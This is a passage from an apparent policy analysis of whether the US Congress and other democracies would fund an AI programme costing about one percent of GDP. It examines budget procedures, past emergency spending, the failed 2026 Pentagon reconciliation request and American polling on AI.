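The finance ministry blamed slow payments. Höslinger and Lay therefore adjusted for the usual delay within each year, but still found that the ordinary budget invested only €5 billion in the first quarter of 2026, compared with the €8.7 billion that past patterns implied. Bad weather may explain part of the gap. The German Council of Economic Experts (2025) had warned that the new rules allowed the government to move planned spending worth up to 1.2 percent of GDP out of the ordinary budget and pay for it with debt.

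A large AI fund could have the same problem. If Congress created one and agencies moved existing computing, drone and research contracts into it, reported AI spending could rise by tens of billions of dollars with little change in what the government bought.

The German reform also makes it easier to pay for one kind of AI work, the protection of information systems. The government can borrow for this without a constitutional limit because it is on the security list and total security spending is already above 1 percent of GDP. A national AI laboratory would be hard to justify under that heading, though parts of one might fit. The Bundestag would still have to approve the money in each budget, but only by an ordinary majority.

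### What a war does differently

The Korean War shows how much a real military threat can raise spending. In April 1950 officials gave President Truman NSC-68, a secret paper that called for a much larger military. Truman was reluctant to pay for it, and his administration was still planning a modest defence budget when North Korea invaded the South on 25 June. By late September Congress had approved more than $11 billion in extra military funding, roughly 4 percent of GDP.

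US defence spending rose from about 5 percent of GDP in fiscal 1950 to nearly 14 percent in fiscal 1953. The Korean War ended in July 1953, but defence spending was still about 9 percent of GDP in 1960. Congress raised taxes to help pay for the build-up, whereas it borrowed for the bank rescue, the stimulus and the pandemic laws.

Nothing comparable happened after the civilian emergencies. The ECB projected in March 2023 that energy support would fall by more than two thirds between 2023 and 2024. American pandemic relief mostly ended within two years. A threat from an enemy can last for decades, and soldiers and weapons have to be paid for every year. Few politicians, however, want to keep sending relief cheques after a recovery. The project behind Cotra's threshold would need five years of funding. Of the civilian cases, only Germany's fund runs longer than that, and its supporters wrote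 it into the constitution.

### The programmes that stayed small

Congress has passed several technology and prevention programmes since 2020, some of them in response to the same emergencies.

| Programme | Yearly cost as a share of GDP | House vote | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation Warp Speed, 2020 | 0.08% | No separate vote | Vaccines within seven months |
| CHIPS and Science Act, 2022 | 0.04% | 243–187 | Grants for chip factories |
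| Inflation Reduction Act, climate measures, 2022 | 0.15% | 220–207 | Congress repealed many of them in 2025 |
| Pandemic preparedness request, 2022 | 0.07% | None | Congress funded very little of it |

Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop Covid vaccines, cost about $18 billion in 2020, or a twelfth of one percent of GDP. Political conditions strongly favoured it because people were dying in large numbers, the economy was partly closed, and the public understood what a vaccine was for. The government launched the programme in May, and regulators authorized the first vaccine in December. Officials backed several candidates using different technologies and paid companies to start production before the trials had finished, so that doses would be ready if a vaccine worked. They found part of the money by moving funds Congress had provided for other pandemic purposes.

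Congress would almost certainly have paid more for a vaccine if more money had made it arrive sooner. Warp Speed was small mainly because vaccines are cheap compared with replacing a whole country's income. We can therefore infer little from it about the most that legislators would pay for a technology in an emergency, though it is evidence against the idea that an emergency automatically makes a technology programme huge.

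The CHIPS Act was slower. A chip shortage closed American car plants in 2021, but Congress did not approve the money until July 2022. The act funded chip factories directly, but for much of its science programme it only authorized future spending. For fiscal 2024 it authorized about $15.6 billion for the National Science Foundation, but Congress appropriated $9.06 billion.

Climate policy has had no single event that forced a vote. When Congress finally passed a large package in 2022, its analysts estimated that the energy and climate measures would cost about $390 billion over ten years. Many were tax credits without a cap, and some private estimates of the cost later reached $1.2 trillion. Even the higher figure would average only about 0.4 percent of GDP a year. The bill passed with Democratic votes alone, and a Republican Congress repealed many of the credits three years later. An AI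 programme that relied on one party's votes would be vulnerable to repeal in the same way.

The failure to prepare for the next pandemic is perhaps the most discouraging case for people who want public money for AI safety. In September 2021 the Biden White House published a $65 billion plan whose goals included being able to design a vaccine within weeks of identifying a new virus. The following year the president asked for about $88 billion over five years, less than 2 percent of the roughly $5 trillion Congress had spent on pandemic relief. Congress reorganized some of the agencies but provided very little of the money.

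The problem was familiar, the plan existed, and Covid would eventually kill more than a million Americans. But by 2022 many voters wanted to stop thinking about the pandemic, and the parties disagreed about vaccines and restrictions. *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing* describes the flood of information, misinformation and polarization around Covid. Such conditions make it hard for campaigners to turn an event into one clear story about what should change. A harmful AI event could easily create the same confusion, especially if experts disagreed about its cause.

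### Does the pattern hold?

The cases suggest that a democracy will spend more than one percent of GDP without a war when many voters or employers are already losing money and the government can pay them quickly. Technology and prevention get much less, probably more because of cost and speed than any general dislike of technology. Relief costs a lot because it goes to millions of recipients, whereas a vaccine or a chip factory has a limited price. Relief money can also be spent quickly. The tax authority sent the first pandemic cheques within three weeks of the vote, but nobody can build $310 billion worth of data centres in that time.

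A state-led AI project differs from Warp Speed on the first point, because it could absorb far more money if legislators offered it, but it fully shares the second problem. Payments to workers who lost their jobs to AI would fit the pattern much better, since the recipients would already be suffering and the government has a benefit system that can reach them.

Germany's infrastructure fund fits the pattern least. It pays for bridges, railways and power grids over twelve years, and it did not take job losses to pass it. An advocate of AI spending could reasonably cite it to show that a democracy will borrow on this scale to modernize its economy. But the fund averages slightly less than one percent of GDP, much of the money has replaced existing investment, and Merz passed it together with rearmament. Voters also use bridges and railways every day, so the government did not have to persuade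 them that they work.

The 2009 stimulus only partly fits the pattern of spending to relieve harm to voters, because it also funded clean energy and research. The bank rescue fits only if banks count as victims, and most voters didn't see them that way. In the 2026 energy shock, European households paid more for energy, but governments still spent little. This suggests that harm to voters isn't enough to produce a vote for large civilian spending, though it may be necessary.

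There are very few cases. The six civilian rows in the first table come from only four crises, two of which stemmed from Russia's war in Ukraine. The other two, the 2008 financial crash and the pandemic, both brought the kind of economic collapse that Jones, Zalányi and Érdi found between periods of steady budget growth. Many other rich democracies also spent more than one percent of GDP on relief in 2009 or 2020, but they were responding to the same two shocks, so their spending adds little independent evidence.

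## How would the money get through a legislature?

Even if an emergency makes legislators want to spend, they still have to pass a bill. The US Congress could provide $310 billion a year for AI through an annual appropriations bill, a supplemental bill with an emergency designation, a reconciliation bill or a stopgap. Each needs a majority in the House of Representatives and the president's signature, or two thirds of both chambers to override a veto. The Senate's requirements depend on the type of bill. Senators can debate an ordinary bill indefinitely, a tactic called the filibuster, unless 60 of the 100 vote to stop.

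| Type of bill | Votes needed in the Senate | Main obstacle for a large AI programme |
|---|---|---|
| Annual appropriations | 60 in practice | The total has no room for it |
| Emergency supplemental | 60 in practice | Both parties must accept that there is an emergency |
| Reconciliation | Simple majority, twice | The governing party must agree with itself |
| Stopgap | 60 in practice | It mostly continues last year's programmes |

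### Annual appropriations

Congress is supposed to pass twelve appropriations bills before each fiscal year begins on 1 October. The appropriations committees set a total and divide it among twelve subcommittees, each of which writes one bill. Dividing the total would be the hardest step for an AI programme. The bill that funds the National Science Foundation was worth about $78 billion in fiscal 2026, and the one that funds the Energy Department was smaller. A $310 billion AI line would be about four times the size of the present science bill, so the subcommittee could not make room by trimming other programmes. Party leaders would have to raise the total, and the other subcommittees would want a share of the increase. Only the defence bill is large enough to hold such a line, which would take up about a third of its present total.

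The 60-vote requirement adds to the cost because the majority party rarely has 60 senators, so the minority can ask for something in return for its votes. Several budget deals of the 2010s raised civilian spending along with defence because Democrats insisted on it. If the minority demanded 50 cents of unrelated spending for each dollar spent on AI, the total would be $465 billion a year.

The money for an AI programme would probably arrive late, because Congress has finished all its appropriations bills on time for only four fiscal years since the late 1970s, most recently for 1997.

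### Emergency supplementals

A supplemental bill provides money outside the annual budget cycle. If Congress designates the money as emergency spending, it doesn't count against the year's budget limits, so supporters don't have to cut other programmes to provide it. The 2020 pandemic laws relied heavily on this exemption.

The law defines an emergency fairly loosely. The money must help prevent or respond to a loss of life or property or a threat to national security, and the need must be sudden, urgent, unforeseen and temporary. An AI programme planned for five years is hardly temporary, but no court enforces the definition. For fiscal 2000, Congress designated about $4.5 billion for the census as emergency spending, although the Constitution requires a census every ten years.

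Any senator can still challenge an emergency designation, and its supporters then need 60 votes to keep it. The president usually has to agree to the designation too. In March 2025, President Trump withheld his agreement from about $2.9 billion that Congress had designated as emergency spending.

The label doesn't guarantee speed either. President Biden asked for about $106 billion in October 2023, mostly for Ukraine, Israel and border security. Congress took six months to pass a $95 billion version because many House Republicans opposed more aid to Ukraine. In June 2026 the White House asked for about $67 billion in extra defence money, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026). More than five months later, the parties were still bargaining over how to pay for the war in Iran.

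### Reconciliation and the Byrd rule

Reconciliation bills can't be filibustered because the law limits Senate debate on them to 20 hours. Both chambers first adopt a budget resolution, which the president doesn't sign. In it, they instruct particular committees to change taxes or spending by stated amounts. Those committees write the changes, the budget committees combine them into one bill, and each chamber votes on it. Before the final Senate vote, senators can offer as many amendments as they like, which the opposition uses to force votes on subjects the majority would rather avoid.

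Reconciliation provides mandatory money, which the appropriations committees don't control. The Congressional Research Service notes that the armed services committees write the defence part. The tax and spending law of July 2025 gave defence about $152 billion this way, without the detailed instructions that normally accompany an appropriations act. Much of that money remains available until September 2029. A single reconciliation law could therefore fund all five years of Cotra's project, about $1.55 trillion, and would need only 51 Senate votes, or 50 plus the vice president's. This funding would be more secure than annual appropriations, although a later Congress could still take back any money that agencies had not committed.

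The Byrd rule limits what else the bill can contain. Any senator can object to a provision that is "extraneous", which removes it unless 60 senators vote to keep it. A provision is extraneous if, for example, it has no effect on the budget, if that effect is merely incidental to a change in policy, or if it adds to deficits after the years the bill covers, usually ten. The Senate parliamentarian advises on whether each disputed provision is extraneous.

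Money to buy chips would pass these tests easily, but a requirement that developers let inspectors examine their models probably would not, because its purpose is regulation. So reconciliation is better suited to paying for a state-led AI project than to controlling one.

Drafters can sometimes avoid the problem by attaching a rule to a grant. In 2025 Republicans wanted to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. The Senate version withheld some federal broadband money from states that regulated AI, and the parliamentarian allowed it under the Byrd rule. The Senate then voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision.

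### Stopgap bills

When Congress misses its deadline, it normally passes a continuing resolution, which funds agencies at roughly last year's rate and usually forbids new programmes. If last year's AI research budget was $2.8 billion, a six-month stopgap would provide about $1.4 billion, whatever the president had requested.

A stopgap spending bill can include exceptions, which Congress calls anomalies, but they are small. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome, Munitions Funding Protections Needed* reports that in November 2026 the White House asked to spend $5 billion more on Golden Dome, its planned missile shield, under the next stopgap. An exception of $310 billion would turn the stopgap into a full spending bill.

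Federal funding was due to expire on 11 December 2026, and Congress had not finished the twelve spending bills for the year that began in October. Trapnell (2026) reports that another funding lapse would be the third of the year in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*. The White House wanted a stopgap through March, while some Democrats preferred February. A new AI programme would have received nothing for almost half of its first year under either plan.

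### Deficits and offsets

In February 2026 the Congressional Budget Office projected a deficit of about $1.9 trillion for the year, or 5.8 percent of GDP. Interest on the debt would cost about $1 trillion. If Congress borrowed to fund an AI programme costing one percent of GDP, the deficit would rise by about a sixth.

The interest would continue after the programme ended. Suppose the government borrowed $310 billion at the end of each of five years, at 4 percent, and borrowed the interest too. The added debt would be:

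310 × (1.04⁵ − 1) ÷ 0.04 ≈ $1,680 billion

Interest on that would be about $67 billion a year, more than seven times the current budget of the National Science Foundation.

Legislators who object to borrowing ask for offsets, which are spending cuts or tax increases that cover the cost. Few existing programmes are large enough to provide the cuts.

| Programme | Approximate yearly federal cost |
|---|---|
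| Medicaid, health insurance for people on low incomes | $670 billion |
| Department of Veterans Affairs | $325 billion |
| AI at the threshold | $310 billion |
| Food assistance (SNAP) | $100 billion |
| Department of Education | $79 billion |
| National Institutes of Health | $49 billion |
| NASA | $24 billion |

Although the table's figures are for different years between fiscal 2024 and 2026, they show that closing the last four programmes completely would not pay for the AI programme. The 2025 law cut nearly $1 trillion from Medicaid over a decade (Mesa, 2026, *Trump pushes $350B military bill*), and the Congressional Budget Office expects it to leave 10 million more people uninsured in 2034. To offset AI spending at the threshold, Congress would need to save about three times as much each year as the Medicaid cut does. If it used taxes instead, it would have to collect about 12 percent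 more in personal income tax or over two thirds more in corporate tax.

A 2010 law also requires automatic cuts when new mandatory spending or tax laws add to the deficit. Congress has always cancelled or postponed these cuts, so they are a weak deterrent.

A party that wants a costly bill enough can pass it despite the deficit. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that the 2025 tax law will add about $3.4 trillion to deficits over ten years, or roughly 0.9 percent of GDP a year. It passed the Senate by 51 votes to 50 and the House by 218 to 214, without a war or recession to force the vote. Most of the cost came from tax cuts, many of which extended existing rates. If the bill had failed, most households would have paid more tax the following year, which would not be true of an AI bill.

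### The fiscal 2027 Pentagon request

In April 2026 the Trump administration asked Congress for $1.5 trillion for defence in fiscal 2027, with $1.15 trillion to come from annual appropriations and $350 billion from reconciliation. The reconciliation request was about 1.1 percent of GDP. It is the closest recent test of whether Congress would approve a new sum of that size, although most of it had little to do with AI.

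The Pentagon, which now also calls itself the Department of War, puts its own discretionary request at $1.1 trillion in its *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026). The higher figure includes defence work in other departments, mainly on nuclear weapons. The overview divides the $350 billion as follows.

| Purpose | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Defence industry, including critical minerals | 113.1 |
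| Next-generation technology and autonomy | 102.5 |
| Munitions | 47.0 |
| "Warrior ethos" | 36.0 |
| Golden Dome missile defence | 17.5 |
| Aircraft | 14.4 |
| Space | 11.7 |
| Ships | 7.7 |

Jules Hurst, then the Pentagon's comptroller, said the department had used the mandatory request for one-time increases and wanted more freedom over when to commit the money. Even if Congress had approved everything, budget authority would have exceeded one percent of GDP for only one year.

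#### How much of it was AI?

About $54.6 billion of the technology money was for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a Pentagon office that mostly buys drones. The request also included $4.2 billion for military AI infrastructure, the part that most clearly counts as AI.

Drones contain some AI, but most of their cost is in airframes, motors and explosives. AI and automation technology made up about 1.5 percent of the Pentagon's 2026 request for autonomous systems. The same share of the group's $54.6 billion would be about $0.8 billion. Adding the infrastructure brings the total to $5 billion, or 0.016 percent of GDP. If software accounted for a tenth of the drone money, the total would be nearly $10 billion, or 0.03 percent of GDP. Counting every dollar in the technology category as AI would give 0.33 percent.

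The Department of War also requested smaller amounts, including $1 billion for an investment fund that could buy stakes in many industries, among them AI hardware. It wanted another $20 billion to cover the expected cost of loans it would make under the $200 billion of lending that Congress had allowed in 2025. Each appropriated dollar would support up to ten dollars of loans.

#### How Congress responded

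Republicans controlled both chambers and could have passed the $350 billion without Democratic votes, but their own appropriators doubted the plan from the start. In June 2026 Susan Collins, the Republican who chaired the Senate Appropriations Committee, warned that the Pentagon was taking a "terrible risk" by relying on reconciliation (Novelly, *'A terrible risk'*, 2026). Mitch McConnell, who chaired the defence subcommittee, said there would probably be no such bill. Mesa recounts that Trump publicly demanded the money the next day.

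House appropriators finished their regular defence bill later that month. It included $1 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, less than 2% of the request.

In July the House adopted a $95 billion budget resolution by two votes. Scripps News' *House Republicans pass $95B budget to fund Iran war, Trump priorities* (2026) called it a long shot. Mesa puts the defence share at $60 billion, about a sixth of what Trump wanted. The figure was $73 billion with intelligence included, according to Sivak and Touchberry's *Senate GOP skeptical of House's defense bill push* (2026), and Senate defence hawks thought even that was far too small. But a larger bill would have lost fiscal conservatives in the House. Roll Call's *Republicans punt budget for reconciliation package into the fall* (2026) describes how Senate Republicans put off their own budget resolution in August after a late-night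 meeting and a call with Trump. Reconciliation could not begin without that resolution.

Senate appropriators waited until after the November elections to publish their bill. In *Defense, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee moved nearly $69 billion, about a fifth of the requested mandatory money, into the regular bill. The committee argued that programmes such as the F-35 fighter need money every year and should not depend on a one-time law. The Autonomous Warfare Group received an additional $3 billion, about an eighteenth of its request. The bill's total stayed at nearly $1.1 trillion, so much of the money for these additions had to come from elsewhere in the bill. Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026) notes that other military programmes could lose out.

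#### After the November elections

On 3 November Democrats won both chambers of Congress. They gained seven Senate seats from Republicans, giving them at least 54, and won about 255 of the 435 House seats, according to Mesa's *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats* (2026). Republicans kept their majorities until January.

Trump urged Republicans in Congress to pass the $350 billion at once, and Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth called that sum the minimum (Rainey, 2026, *Trump Renews Call for $350 Billion Defense Package*). Senate Republicans formally promised to try, but they could lose only three votes. Rand Paul of Kentucky called the bill "tone-deaf", and Josh Hawley of Missouri was also unwilling to support it. On 18 November, Majority Leader John Thune said it was an "open question" whether he had the votes (CBS News, *Thune says it's still an "open question"*).

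Passing the package was no easier in the House. Jodey Arrington, the Republican chair of the House budget committee, thought it could not pass without spending cuts. But the cuts would probably have to come from health care, and *Republicans lost hope in Reconciliation 3.0* (Santaliz, 2026) reports that senators feared this would invite amendments reversing the Medicaid cuts of 2025. House leaders also struggled to get their members to attend. On the day Thune spoke, 14 Republicans were absent, and the leaders cancelled a procedural vote on other bills.

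Mike Rogers, who chaired the House Armed Services Committee and supported higher defence spending, said that a $350 billion bill was "not going to happen". On 19 November, Rosenberg judged that any further reconciliation bill was increasingly unlikely, though still possible (*Republican Hopes Fade for Passing Major Lame-Duck Priorities*, 2026). Democrats had also threatened to let the government shut down if Republicans went ahead (Lynch, *Republicans finally surrender as their last hope flames out*). On 15 December, Republicans were due to lose another Senate seat to the winner of a special election in Ohio.

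The parties were instead negotiating a much smaller sum. In early December, Senate Republicans were open to limiting money for the Iran war in exchange for billions of dollars to replace munitions, according to Political Wire's *Shutdown Deal Could Hinge On Trump* (2026). Hurst put the munitions need at $45 billion, about an eighth of the original request. Cohen (2026), in *BGOV Budget*, reports that the first weekend of December ended without a deal.

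From January, Republicans will no longer be able to pass a reconciliation bill on their own. Democrats will have the simple majorities they need to pass one, but Trump could veto it, and they are well short of the two thirds needed in each chamber to override him. For at least two years, neither party will be able to fund a large AI programme alone. An appropriations bill would need Trump's signature and, even if every Democratic senator supported it, the votes of about six Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. The Senate could abolish the filibuster by a simple majority, but Trump could still veto the bill.

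### How far the example carries over to AI

The $350 billion request had advantages that a peacetime AI programme would lack. The president wanted it, his party controlled Congress, and the country was at war and running short of missiles. Defence contractors employ people in most states, and Congress has funded the Pentagon every year since it opened. If that request could not pass in these conditions, $310 billion a year for AI looks very unlikely.

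The war in Iran makes the case less clear, because it also reduced support for the request. Congress had never authorized the war, and in July Senate Democrats blocked the annual defence policy bill in protest, as ABC News' *Senate Democrats block $1 trillion defense bill in protest over Iran war* (2026) reports. Jack Reed, their leading member on the Armed Services Committee, said he could not support a bill that enabled the war. Without the war, some Democrats might have accepted more military spending, and an AI programme would not necessarily face the same objection. But only the regular bills needed Democratic votes. The reconciliation package did not, and it failed to advance because Republicans disagreed about its size and cost.

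Their objections would mostly apply to AI as well. Eli Crane, a conservative House Republican from Arizona, told Santaliz that he did not oppose funding the Pentagon and asked, "are we just going to add this to the debt". Members would ask the same about an AI programme financed by borrowing, and they would be less attached to its purpose than to defence. But some legislators may have objected because defence spending was already due to grow a great deal through the regular budget. That objection would not apply to AI, where spending starts from a few billion dollars.

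The war also influenced which parts of the request survived. Munitions remained in the December negotiations because the military had used them up and the shortage was easy to measure. The largest sums for autonomy did not address a similar shortage. An emergency seems to help programmes that repair its damage much more than other programmes in the same bill.

The Pentagon put nearly all of some programmes into reconciliation, which left them with little money if the bill failed. Ken Calvert, the Republican who chaired the House defence appropriations subcommittee, had told officials in April to put their priorities in the regular budget or a supplemental. Supporters of an AI programme would face a similar choice between a large sum at once through reconciliation and a small one in the regular bill that they could defend and enlarge each year.

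Cuts to civilian research made a bipartisan deal harder. The president's 2027 budget would raise military spending by 44 percent and cut domestic spending by about $73 billion, or 10 percent. It would take about $5 billion from the National Institutes of Health, on top of the deep cut to the National Science Foundation. Rosa DeLauro, the leading Democrat on the House Appropriations Committee, attacked the budget for combining a record defence increase with civilian cuts. A request that paid for military AI by cutting university science would lose the support of many legislators who might otherwise back public AI research.

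Congress had mostly ignored similar proposals for 2026, raising the National Institutes of Health's budget by $415 million instead of cutting it deeply. Appropriators from both parties protect existing research programmes. That helps the small AI programmes already in the budget, but a new one would be hard to fund by cutting existing research.

### Parliamentary systems

In a parliamentary system, the government normally leads a majority of the legislature, so it has the votes to pass its own budget. In Britain, only ministers can propose public spending. The House of Commons last refused a government's spending request in 1919, over a second bathroom for the Lord Chancellor. The House of Lords can delay a money bill by only a month. If a prime minister with a secure majority wanted to spend one percent of GDP on AI, about £30 billion, Parliament could approve it within weeks.

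The harder part would be persuading the Treasury and the bond market. The British government sets its own fiscal rules, and in November 2025 it had about £22 billion to spare against the main one, which covers day-to-day spending. Data centres would mostly count as investment, which a separate debt rule limits. Ministers can rewrite these rules, but lenders may react badly. In September 2022 Liz Truss's government, which had a large majority in Parliament, announced about £45 billion of tax cuts without saying how it would pay for them. Government borrowing costs rose sharply, and within weeks Truss reversed most of the plan and resigned.

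Fiscal rules are stronger where courts enforce them. In November 2023 Germany's constitutional court cancelled €60 billion of borrowing authority that the government had moved from pandemic relief to its climate fund, which was also due to subsidize chip factories. The three governing parties then could not agree how to fill the gap. The coalition collapsed a year later, after the finance minister refused to suspend the debt brake, the constitutional limit on borrowing, for the 2025 budget. Germany has since loosened that limit, which required a two-thirds vote in parliament.

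EU members must also follow common limits on spending growth. In 2025 the EU allowed governments to exceed them by up to 1.5 percent of GDP a year for four years, but only for defence. A European government could therefore borrow more easily for military AI than for a civilian laboratory.

A prime minister without a majority can be weaker than an American president. No bloc has controlled France's National Assembly since 2024. Deputies removed Michel Barnier's government in December 2024 over the social security budget, and François Bayrou's in September 2025 over a plan to save about €44 billion. A government in that position could not add a large AI programme or make the cuts to pay for one. Even a small coalition partner can block a budget by threatening to leave.

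South Korea has a president, as the United States does, but its budget process favours the executive much more. The constitution bars the National Assembly from increasing spending or adding items without the government's consent, and the budget passes by simple majority. When the opposition controlled the Assembly in late 2024, it cut 4.1 trillion won from the president's budget. A year later President Lee's party had the majority, and the Assembly approved his threefold increase in AI spending within about a month. Whether one party controls both branches, and whether the minority can block a bill, seems to matter more than whether the country has a president or a prime minister. Consistent with this, Bryan Jones and his colleagues found that budgets change in much the same pattern under both systems.

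A government that can approve money quickly can also cancel it quickly. In 2023 and 2024, Britain's Conservative government promised £800 million for a supercomputer in Edinburgh and £500 million for AI computing. Labour won the July 2024 election and shelved both within a month because its predecessor had not set aside the money. In June 2025, Labour revived the Edinburgh supercomputer with up to £750 million.

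## Would voters support paying for it?

A government with enough votes can pass an unpopular budget, but its members usually want to be re-elected. Polls of Americans since 2025 are discouraging for anyone who wants to spend one percent of GDP on building AI. More people support federal funding for AI research than oppose it, but most think AI is advancing too quickly and few want a data centre nearby. The major pollsters do not appear to have asked whether people would accept higher taxes or lose services to pay for an AI programme, so the best available clues are polls about defence, science and climate change.

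### Federal money for AI research

*U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026), from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, reports the poll closest to the subject. The poll surveyed 2,519 American adults online between 7 and 16 October 2025. About 46.5 percent agreed that, overall, they supported "federal funding for research that involves artificial intelligence", 32.2 percent disagreed, and 21.3 percent did neither.

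Support was lukewarm. Half of those who agreed chose "somewhat agree". Of all respondents, 6.8 percent strongly agreed, while 10.8 percent strongly disagreed. Strong opinions matter in politics because people who hold them are more likely to write to their representatives or change their vote.

AI research was more popular than federal funding for it. About 61 percent supported the research and 52 percent supported industry funding. At least some Americans therefore like AI research but don't want the government to pay for it, perhaps because they know companies already do.

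Eom and colleagues introduced AI with examples such as self-driving cars and apps that recommend films, and mentioned its uses in medicine and the military. They did not specify an amount or a tax. A respondent who agreed could easily have pictured a few university grants, which is roughly what the government funds now.

Democrats were more favourable (54 percent) than Republicans (45 percent) or independents (39 percent). The report's summary lists some subgroup results under the wrong question, but the figures given here come from an appendix table whose totals match the overall result.

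Science in general is more popular than AI. Research!America, a group that campaigns for research funding, commissioned an online poll of 1,007 adults in January 2026. Its *2026 Survey Data for Advocacy* (2026) reports that 68 percent thought Congress should "invest more taxpayer dollars to advance science and technology". The rest were split about evenly between "no" and "not sure". The wording encourages a yes, since few people object to investing in advances, and it specifies no amount.

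Research!America (2026) also reports that two thirds of Americans would pay more tax if they knew the money would go to medical research. Of these results, this comes closest to measuring willingness to pay, but someone who would pay an extra $5 a year would give the same answer as someone who would pay $2,000.

Supporters of an AI programme might do well to present it as medical research. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked people how AI would affect 13 areas of life over the next decade. Medical research was the only area where more people expected a positive effect (57 percent) than a negative one (16 percent). Labels can change answers a great deal. In the General Social Survey, a long-running American poll, far more people say the government spends too little on "assistance to the poor" than on "welfare".

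A programme costing one percent of GDP would have about six times the budget of the National Institutes of Health, and opponents would soon point out that most of the money was going on chips. AI is also becoming less popular. Research!America's *National Survey Shows Americans Want Congress to Invest More in Science* (2026) found that 49 percent of adults see AI more as a risk than as an improvement in their lives, up from 33 percent in 2020.

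### Leading the world in AI

Many Americans want their country to lead in AI, though the share depends on how pollsters ask the question. For *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), RAND, a research organization that often works for the US government, surveyed 2,000 Americans in spring 2025. Respondents rated how important it is for the United States to lead the world in developing and using AI, from 0 (unimportant) to 10 (critical to the national interest). Seventy-two percent gave a rating of at least 6, and 37 percent gave a 10.

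*What Americans think about the global AI race* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports on a survey of 3,488 adults conducted from 22 to 28 June 2026. Forty-three percent said it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead in developing AI, 34 percent said it was somewhat important, and 22 percent said it was not too important or not at all important.

RAND and Pew used different response scales, so the difference between RAND's 72 percent and Pew's 43 percent a year later doesn't show that support for AI leadership fell. A person who thinks leadership is moderately important might give it a 6 or 7 on RAND's scale, which puts them in the 72 percent, and choose "somewhat important" in Pew's survey, which leaves them out of the 43 percent. If we add Pew's "somewhat important" group, its figure is 77 percent, and support seems to have risen. RAND also asked about AI "development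 and use" while Pew asked only about development, and the two organizations drew respondents from different panels.

Americans' concern about Chinese AI stayed high and roughly flat during a year of very rapid AI progress. In June 2025, the Reagan Institute, which promotes the former president's ideas about military strength, found that 78 percent of respondents were extremely or somewhat concerned about China developing more advanced AI than the United States. When it asked the same question a year later, the figure was 75 percent, according to its *U.S. National Survey of Foreign Policy Attitudes* (2026). The Institute interviewed 1,254 adults between 26 May and 3 June 2026 but asked only about half of them the China questions, so the three-point drop could easily be chance.

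According to Pew Research Center, 36 percent of Americans think China is ahead in AI, and 12 percent think the United States is. Another 18 percent think the two are level, and a third are unsure. A politician could use this to argue that the country must catch up. But many people already believe that China is winning, and they have not responded by demanding a national effort. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, October 2026) reported that slightly fewer than half of adults thought it highly important for the government's AI policy to promote competition with China. About eight in ten said the same of keeping AI under human control.

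Voters also seem unwilling to accept much risk for the sake of the AI race. In March 2026, Napolitan News Service (2026) asked 1,000 registered voters whether it was riskier to let companies develop AI with limited regulation or to impose strict rules that might allow countries like China to take the lead. Forty-three percent said limited regulation was the bigger risk, and 33 percent said strict rules were.

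### Too fast, and too close to home

Two polls with different methods found similar views on the pace of AI. YouGov (2026) surveyed 1,559 adult citizens from its volunteer online panel for The Economist from 25 to 27 July. It found that 63 percent thought AI was advancing too quickly, 24 percent thought the pace was about right, and 2 percent thought it was too slow. Ortutay and Sanders describe a poll by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, conducted two months later among 2,140 adults from a randomly recruited panel. The corresponding figures were 64, 27 and 8 percent.

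The main reason to spend $310 billion a year on building AI is to get it sooner, and few voters want that. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 30 percent of adults wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, and another 47 percent wanted them to slow down.

Spending on protection from AI fits public opinion much better. The same Quinnipiac University Poll found that 73 percent were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and 86 percent would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. In a May Fox News poll of 1,002 registered voters, 80 percent put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*).

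But these questions are about rules, which cost taxpayers very little. Somebody who wants the government to inspect AI companies may see no reason for it to spend hundreds of billions of dollars, and may think the companies should pay for the inspections. Many people also doubt the government would do the job well. In a May survey of 2,064 adults, CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026), two thirds thought government policy would probably or certainly fail to make sure AI was used appropriately.

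In the September poll that Ortutay and Sanders describe, protecting workers is about as popular as keeping AI under human control, and Democrats and Republicans largely agree on it. Unlike safety standards, income support for displaced workers costs a lot of public money, so voters would probably accept spending more than one percent of GDP on it more readily than on the other two purposes. Nobody seems to have tested this by asking voters about a specific cost.

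Local opposition to data centres is a more immediate problem for a programme that would spend most of its money on computing hardware. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked people whether they would support or oppose new ones being built in their area. Opposition rose from 49 percent of 1,330 adults in February and March 2026 to 61 percent of 1,320 in June and July. Strong opposition rose from 31 to 44 percent, and support fell from 21 to 14 percent. Most respondents took part in both surveys, so many people must have changed their minds within four months.

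ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports an October poll, conducted with the Washington Post and Ipsos, in which about two thirds of respondents opposed new data centres anywhere in the United States. Even more opposed building them in their own community, but not wanting one nearby doesn't explain much of the overall opposition.

### What happens when the question names a cost

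In its July survey, YouGov asked about increasing the Defense Department's budget from $891 billion in 2026 to $1.14 trillion in 2027. The increase of $249 billion is 0.8 percent of GDP, close to the one percent threshold, and about $1,860 per household, although the question didn't express it in either of these ways. Thirty percent were in favour and 55 percent were opposed.

Some of the opposition was about the president and the war in Iran. The increase was favoured by 65 percent of Republicans but only 11 percent of Democrats, and 60 percent of all respondents thought the country was spending too much on the war. An AI programme from a more popular president in peacetime might do better. But defence is a familiar function of government with a large and loyal constituency, while AI is neither familiar nor well liked.

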